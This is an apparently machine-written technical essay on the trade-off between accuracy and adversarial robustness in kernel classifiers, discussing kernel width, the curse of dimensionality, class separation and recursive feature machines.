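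The penalty measures the slope only at the training points, and with a narrow Gaussian kernel that slope can be close to zero even when the boundary is near. In the earlier example with a single training point, the slope at that point is zero at every width, so the penalty is zero even at γ = 100, where the boundary is only 0.083 away. Reducing the slope can move the boundary further from the data when the kernel is wider, but with a narrow kernel, training could lower the penalty mainly by flattening the score around each training point, which would also make PGD less effective.

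## What locality costs in accuracy

A classifier with a narrow kernel has almost no information about an input far from every training example. As an illustration, the training image nearest to a test image of a handwritten digit could plausibly be at an ℓ2 distance of 6.

| γ | σ | Similarity at distance 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

At γ = 1, no training image noticeably affects the score, so an SVM with a nonzero bias assigns the test image to the default class. With 600 positive and 400 negative training points, a very narrow kernel makes positive the default. If test inputs have the same mix and none lies close to a negative training point, clean accuracy is 60%, however different the two classes are.

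Robust accuracy is also 60% at any budget too small to move a positive input into one of the negative regions. A classifier can therefore lose very little accuracy under attack because its output barely depends on its input.

A classifier with no bias term has no default class. As its kernel narrows, its clean accuracy approaches that of the nearest-neighbour rule, which can be quite good. Kernel ridge regression, as Yadav and colleagues use it, has no bias term.

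### How many examples a local kernel needs

If an input must lie within some radius of a training example to get the right label, halving that radius increases the number of examples needed to cover the same region. The number doubles along a line, quadruples on a flat surface, and grows by a factor of about 2ᵏ in k dimensions. For k = 10, the factor is 1,024, so MNIST's 60,000 training images would have to grow to about 61 million. Doubling the training set in 10 dimensions reduces the typical spacing between examples by only 7%.

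Here k is the number of dimensions along which the data actually vary, not the number of pixels. Salvatore and colleagues estimate 10 to 20 dimensions for a class of small photographs, which gives a factor between a thousand and a million.

This calculation is too pessimistic for data that form clusters. It also assumes that every part of the space needs its own examples. The nearest-neighbour rule classifies a test input correctly if the closest example has the same class, so two large regions with a simple boundary between them need few examples. The number of examples needed then depends on how often the correct label changes across the space.

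### When the correct label changes often

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005) developed this argument in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*. They considered algorithms that assume only that the function to be learned is smooth, and that express this assumption through a local kernel. When the function varies a lot, these algorithms suffer from the curse of dimensionality, meaning that the amount of data they need grows explosively with the number of dimensions. Their longer technical report, *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* (2005), explicitly includes SVMs with Gaussian kernels.

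A parity task shows how badly this can go. Take ten features that are each 0 or 1, and call an input positive if an even number of them are 1. There are 1,024 possible inputs. Suppose that a kernel classifier has 1,023 of them as training examples and has to label the last, which is positive. Its ten nearest neighbours each differ from it in one feature, so all ten are negative. If every training point has the same weight and there is no bias, the score is

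(1 − e^(−γ))¹⁰ − 1,

which is negative at every kernel width. The classifier gets the missing input wrong although its training set contains 99.9% of all inputs. Fitting the weights does not help. If they reproduce all 1,023 training labels exactly, the score becomes 1 − (1 + e^(−γ))¹⁰, which is also always negative.

The rule is simple, since a classifier that first counted the 1s would have only eleven cases to learn. Bengio and colleagues note that a highly variable function may have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can produce it. They take this as a sign that non-local algorithms could learn such functions without much specific knowledge of the task.

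Real image classes are far less irregular than parity, but they vary in ways that pixel distance handles badly. A digit that can sit up to two pixels from the centre in each direction has 25 possible positions. A narrow enough kernel needs examples of most of them, while a classifier that ignores position needs only one. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of methods that learn features from data, criticises fixed local kernels because they need examples everywhere the function varies.

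### The width experiment of 2026

Yadav and colleagues trained kernel ridge regression with different kernel widths σ on SVHN, FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, then attacked each model with PGD. With the Laplacian kernel, smaller values of σ could lower clean accuracy but often gave higher robust accuracy as the attack budget grew. The pattern was less regular with the Gaussian kernel and depended more on the dataset.

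In discussing the results, they omit this difference and say simply that a smaller σ increases robustness. The evidence supports that as a general tendency only for the Laplacian kernel.

The experiment also held the ridge penalty λ fixed, and the same λ smooths a wide-kernel model much more than a narrow-kernel one. Take two training points with labels 1 and −1, a distance 1 apart, with similarity s. Kernel ridge regression gives the positive point a score of

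(1 − s)/(1 − s + λ).

With a Gaussian kernel and λ = 0.1, the score is 0.90 at σ = 0.5 but 0.17 at σ = 5. Changing σ therefore changes both how far each example's influence reaches and how closely the model fits its training labels.

Using the same penalty λ at every width probably didn't create the apparent advantage of narrow kernels. When Yadav and colleagues held σ fixed and varied λ, a stronger penalty could improve robustness at larger budgets on the three greyscale datasets, though not consistently on SVHN. If the same is true at other widths, the fixed penalty favoured the wide kernels. But it may also have reduced their clean accuracy, in which case the comparison understates how much accuracy is lost by narrowing the kernel. Choosing λ separately for each width would settle this.

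A larger problem is that the width experiment relied on PGD, which can stall or move the wrong way when the kernel is narrow. Robust accuracy could rise because the boundary is further away or because the attack is less effective, and the experiment can't show which.

Yadav and colleagues ran a related test, also with PGD, on Matérn kernels, in which a parameter ν controls smoothness. The Laplacian kernel has ν = 1/2, and the Gaussian is the limit as ν grows. On SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, robust accuracy fell as ν rose, while FashionMNIST showed no clear pattern. They used the same σ and λ for every ν, with values that gave close to the best clean accuracy. This limits the loss of accuracy, but kernels with the same σ and different ν still differ in how quickly their similarity falls with distance.

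### Robustness without a loss of accuracy?

Han and Rubinstein claimed that a narrower kernel protects an SVM against gradient descent without sacrificing accuracy. Their digit results support this over the widths they tried. On 3s and 4s from MNIST, for example, accuracy was 99.5% at γ = 0.01 and 99.8% at γ = 0.5. On all ten USPS digits, it rose from 89.9% at γ = 0.02 to 95.0% at γ = 0.5.

However, they also changed the SVM's penalty C, which fell from 10,000 to 100 as γ rose on the ten USPS digits. They justified using a smaller C in some cases by noting that C affected the attack's success rate much less than γ did, but this doesn't show that C had little effect on accuracy.

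On Spambase, making the kernel very narrow lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy rose from 91.3% at γ = 0.2 to 92.9% between γ = 1 and γ = 10, then fell to 91.4% at γ = 100. At γ = 100, the filter misclassified about 24 more of the 1,601 test emails than at its peak accuracy. From γ = 1 to γ = 100, the share of spam that evaded the filter fell from 41.0% to 13.3%. Han and Rubinstein acknowledge that the Spambase model may be overfitting when γ is large enough to stop most attacks.

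These results are compatible with those of Yadav and colleagues. Accuracy usually peaks at an intermediate width, so narrowing a kernel improves accuracy until it reaches the peak and reduces it after that. The digit experiments mostly used widths above or close to this peak. Even at γ = 0.5, most test digits must still have been similar enough to training digits for the kernel terms to matter. Han and Rubinstein also did not show that a model can become truly robust without losing accuracy, because their own quotient attack succeeded every time against the ten-class MNIST model.

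### Are the classes too close together?

A loss of accuracy would be unavoidable if images of different classes were so close together that an attacker could turn one into another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested this on four datasets. They call classes r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. The table gives the smallest distances they found in ℓ∞, with the budget that experiments typically allow:

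| Data | From a test image to a training image of another class | Between training images of different classes | Typical budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, so the attacker cannot move two images of different classes to the same point. The SVHN figure leaves out three training images, two of which are copies of the same picture with different labels. Restricted ImageNet also contains a few duplicates and very noisy images.

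Yang and colleagues then prove that r-separated classes always allow a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to every change of size up to r. For two classes, its score is

f(x) = [distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class]/(2r).

Moving the input by δ changes each distance by at most δ, so the score changes by at most δ/r. An unmodified positive example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the other, so its score is at least 1, and no change smaller than r can bring it to zero. The same argument works for negative examples. On MNIST, r is about 0.37, so a classifier can label every image in the dataset correctly even if an attacker may move each one by up to 0.3.

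They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy isn't inherent, and they attribute it to training methods. The networks they trained for robustness did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed this gap for two of the training methods and improved test accuracy with and without an attack.

The measurements cover only the images in each dataset. Other possible images from different classes may be much closer together, although Yang and colleagues reason that such pairs must be rare if none appears in the test set. Their result is also consistent with theoretical examples of an unavoidable trade-off, including the earlier one with weak pixels, because the classes in those examples overlap.

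### A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn

The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof measures distances to every possible image in each class, while a nearest-neighbour classifier has only the training images. Both have a guaranteed distance of (d₂ − d₁)/2, where d₁ is the distance to the nearest example of the correct class and d₂ is the distance to the nearest example of any other class. In the proof d₁ is zero, but with only training images it can be large. Shifting a stroke by one pixel can turn a blank pixel black, which puts two images of the same digit almost 1 apart in ℓ∞. Since no two images can be more than 1 apart, the guaranteed distance is then close to zero. Even when the classes are well separated, a nearest-neighbour classifier therefore needs training images that cover each class closely.

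*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues more generally that robust classification needs more data. It describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learner can easily find a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. It cautions that this doesn't imply a learner could also find the robust classifier.

A small example shows why that conclusion fails. Let ten features each be 1 or −1, and assign each of the 1,024 combinations a random label. Add an eleventh feature that is 0.01 for positive inputs and −0.01 for negative ones. A linear classifier that uses only this last feature is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can flip the feature's sign on any input. A robust classifier must instead learn the label of each combination. A training set of 100 examples covers at most 100 combinations,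 and the classifier can do no better than chance on the others, so its expected robust accuracy is at most about 55%.

### When more data is enough

In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that some local classifiers become both accurate and robust as the training set grows without limit. When the classes are well separated, this holds for nearest neighbours and for kernel classifiers whose kernel falls faster than any inverse power of distance, as the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels do.

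The condition on the kernel matters because distant training points can vastly outnumber nearby ones. Suppose ten points of the correct class lie at distance 1 from an input and a million points of the other class lie at distance 5. If each point is weighted by 1/d², the distant points outweigh the nearby ones by 40,000 to 10. Narrowing this kernel, by dividing distances by a smaller width, multiplies both totals by the same factor and so never changes the result. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the nearby points outweigh the distant ones by 6.1 to 3.7, and at σ = 0.5 the distant ones have practically no influence.

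Classical kernel classifiers are simple votes of this kind. An SVM also learns a weight for each training point and a bias, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to it. When the kernel is very narrow, a nonzero bias can create a default class and prevent the SVM from approaching the nearest-neighbour rule.

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* tested the theory on finite samples. For each test input, it checked a grid of points throughout the region where the label should stay the same. This is more thorough than a gradient attack, which can fail when the gradient vanishes, but it is practical only when there are few features. A classifier with an exponential kernel approached the highest possible robust accuracy in every case, but one with a polynomial kernel, which does not meet the theory's conditions, did not.

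The exponential kernel needed more data when the regions were larger, as the coverage argument predicts. A guarantee that assumes unlimited data doesn't limit how much data the kernel may need. For images with 10 or 20 dimensions of variation, the number of examples required could far exceed the size of any existing dataset.

### Deep networks of local units

A deep network could in principle reduce the need for coverage by learning features in which images of the same class lie close together. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep RBF networks but could not fit them well even to the training data. They saw a general trade-off between the ease of training linear models and the resistance of nonlinear models to attack, and hoped better optimisation methods would eventually remove it.

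Locality can also reduce accuracy by making centres hard to train, which is a separate problem from a shortage of examples. A Gaussian unit's output depends only on the difference between the input and the unit's centre, so its slope with respect to the centre has the same size as its slope with respect to the input. The flatness that stalls a gradient attack also stops gradient descent from moving a badly placed centre towards the data.

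Later designs worked around the difficulty, with different effects on accuracy. Habib Zadeh and colleagues used distances only in the last layer, and their network lost no clean accuracy on MNIST until they let it reject inputs. De Alfaro's pseudogradient let him train every layer, but his network was 1.6 percentage points less accurate on clean digits than one with rectified linear units.

### Learning the distance measure

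Another approach is to keep the kernel and learn which differences between inputs matter. As *Representation Learning* points out, learning features and then training a kernel machine on them amounts to learning the kernel. Recursive feature machines do this by replacing the squared distance ‖x − z‖² with

(x − z)ᵀM(x − z),

where M is a matrix. At first, M is the identity and the distance is the ordinary one. The algorithm trains a kernel classifier, computes the gradient of its score at each training point, and sets M to the average of ∇f∇fᵀ. It then retrains the classifier with the new distance and repeats the process.

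If only one of ten features affects the label, a recursive feature machine's gradients point along that feature, and the distance it learns from them ignores the other nine. Halving the radius that each example covers then requires twice as many examples instead of 1,024 times as many. The machine can therefore stay local and still generalise to inputs that differ greatly from the training examples only in irrelevant features.

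The learned distance can also preserve a weakness. In the earlier tilted-boundary example, the score was x₁ + 10x₂, and genuine inputs hardly varied in x₂. The gradient is (1, 10) everywhere, so the learned distance between two inputs is |Δx₁ + 10Δx₂|, where Δ is the difference in each feature. An attacker can therefore move an input as far under this distance by changing x₂ by 0.1 as by changing x₁ by 1.

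Yadav and colleagues found both effects on SVHN. They started from a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.05 and let the recursive feature machine learn its own distance. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Budget in ℓ∞ | Original kernel | After feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6 | 82.5 |
| 1/255 | 58.2 | 71.1 |
| 2/255 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| 4/255 | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| 8/255 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| 20/255 | 21.3 | 9.8 |
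| 40/255 | 15.8 | 2.3 |

Feature learning raised clean accuracy by about 20 points, but the original kernel was more accurate under attacks with a budget of 4/255 or more. Part of that advantage may come from attacks that stalled, because at σ = 0.05 two images a distance 1 apart have a similarity of only about 10⁻⁸⁷.

Among the other datasets, ordinary kernel ridge regression was more robust than the recursive feature machine on KMNIST and QMNIST, and about equally robust on FashionMNIST. With the Laplacian kernel, robust accuracy fell with more rounds of feature learning. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless say that recursive feature machines keep nearly all of the original kernel's robustness, which is hard to reconcile with the SVHN figures.

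The Gaussian recursive feature machine was still the most robust model tested on SVHN, but its accuracy was 21.3% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. According to Yang and colleagues' measurements, the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to label the images perfectly at that budget, so the distance between classes does not explain the shortfall.
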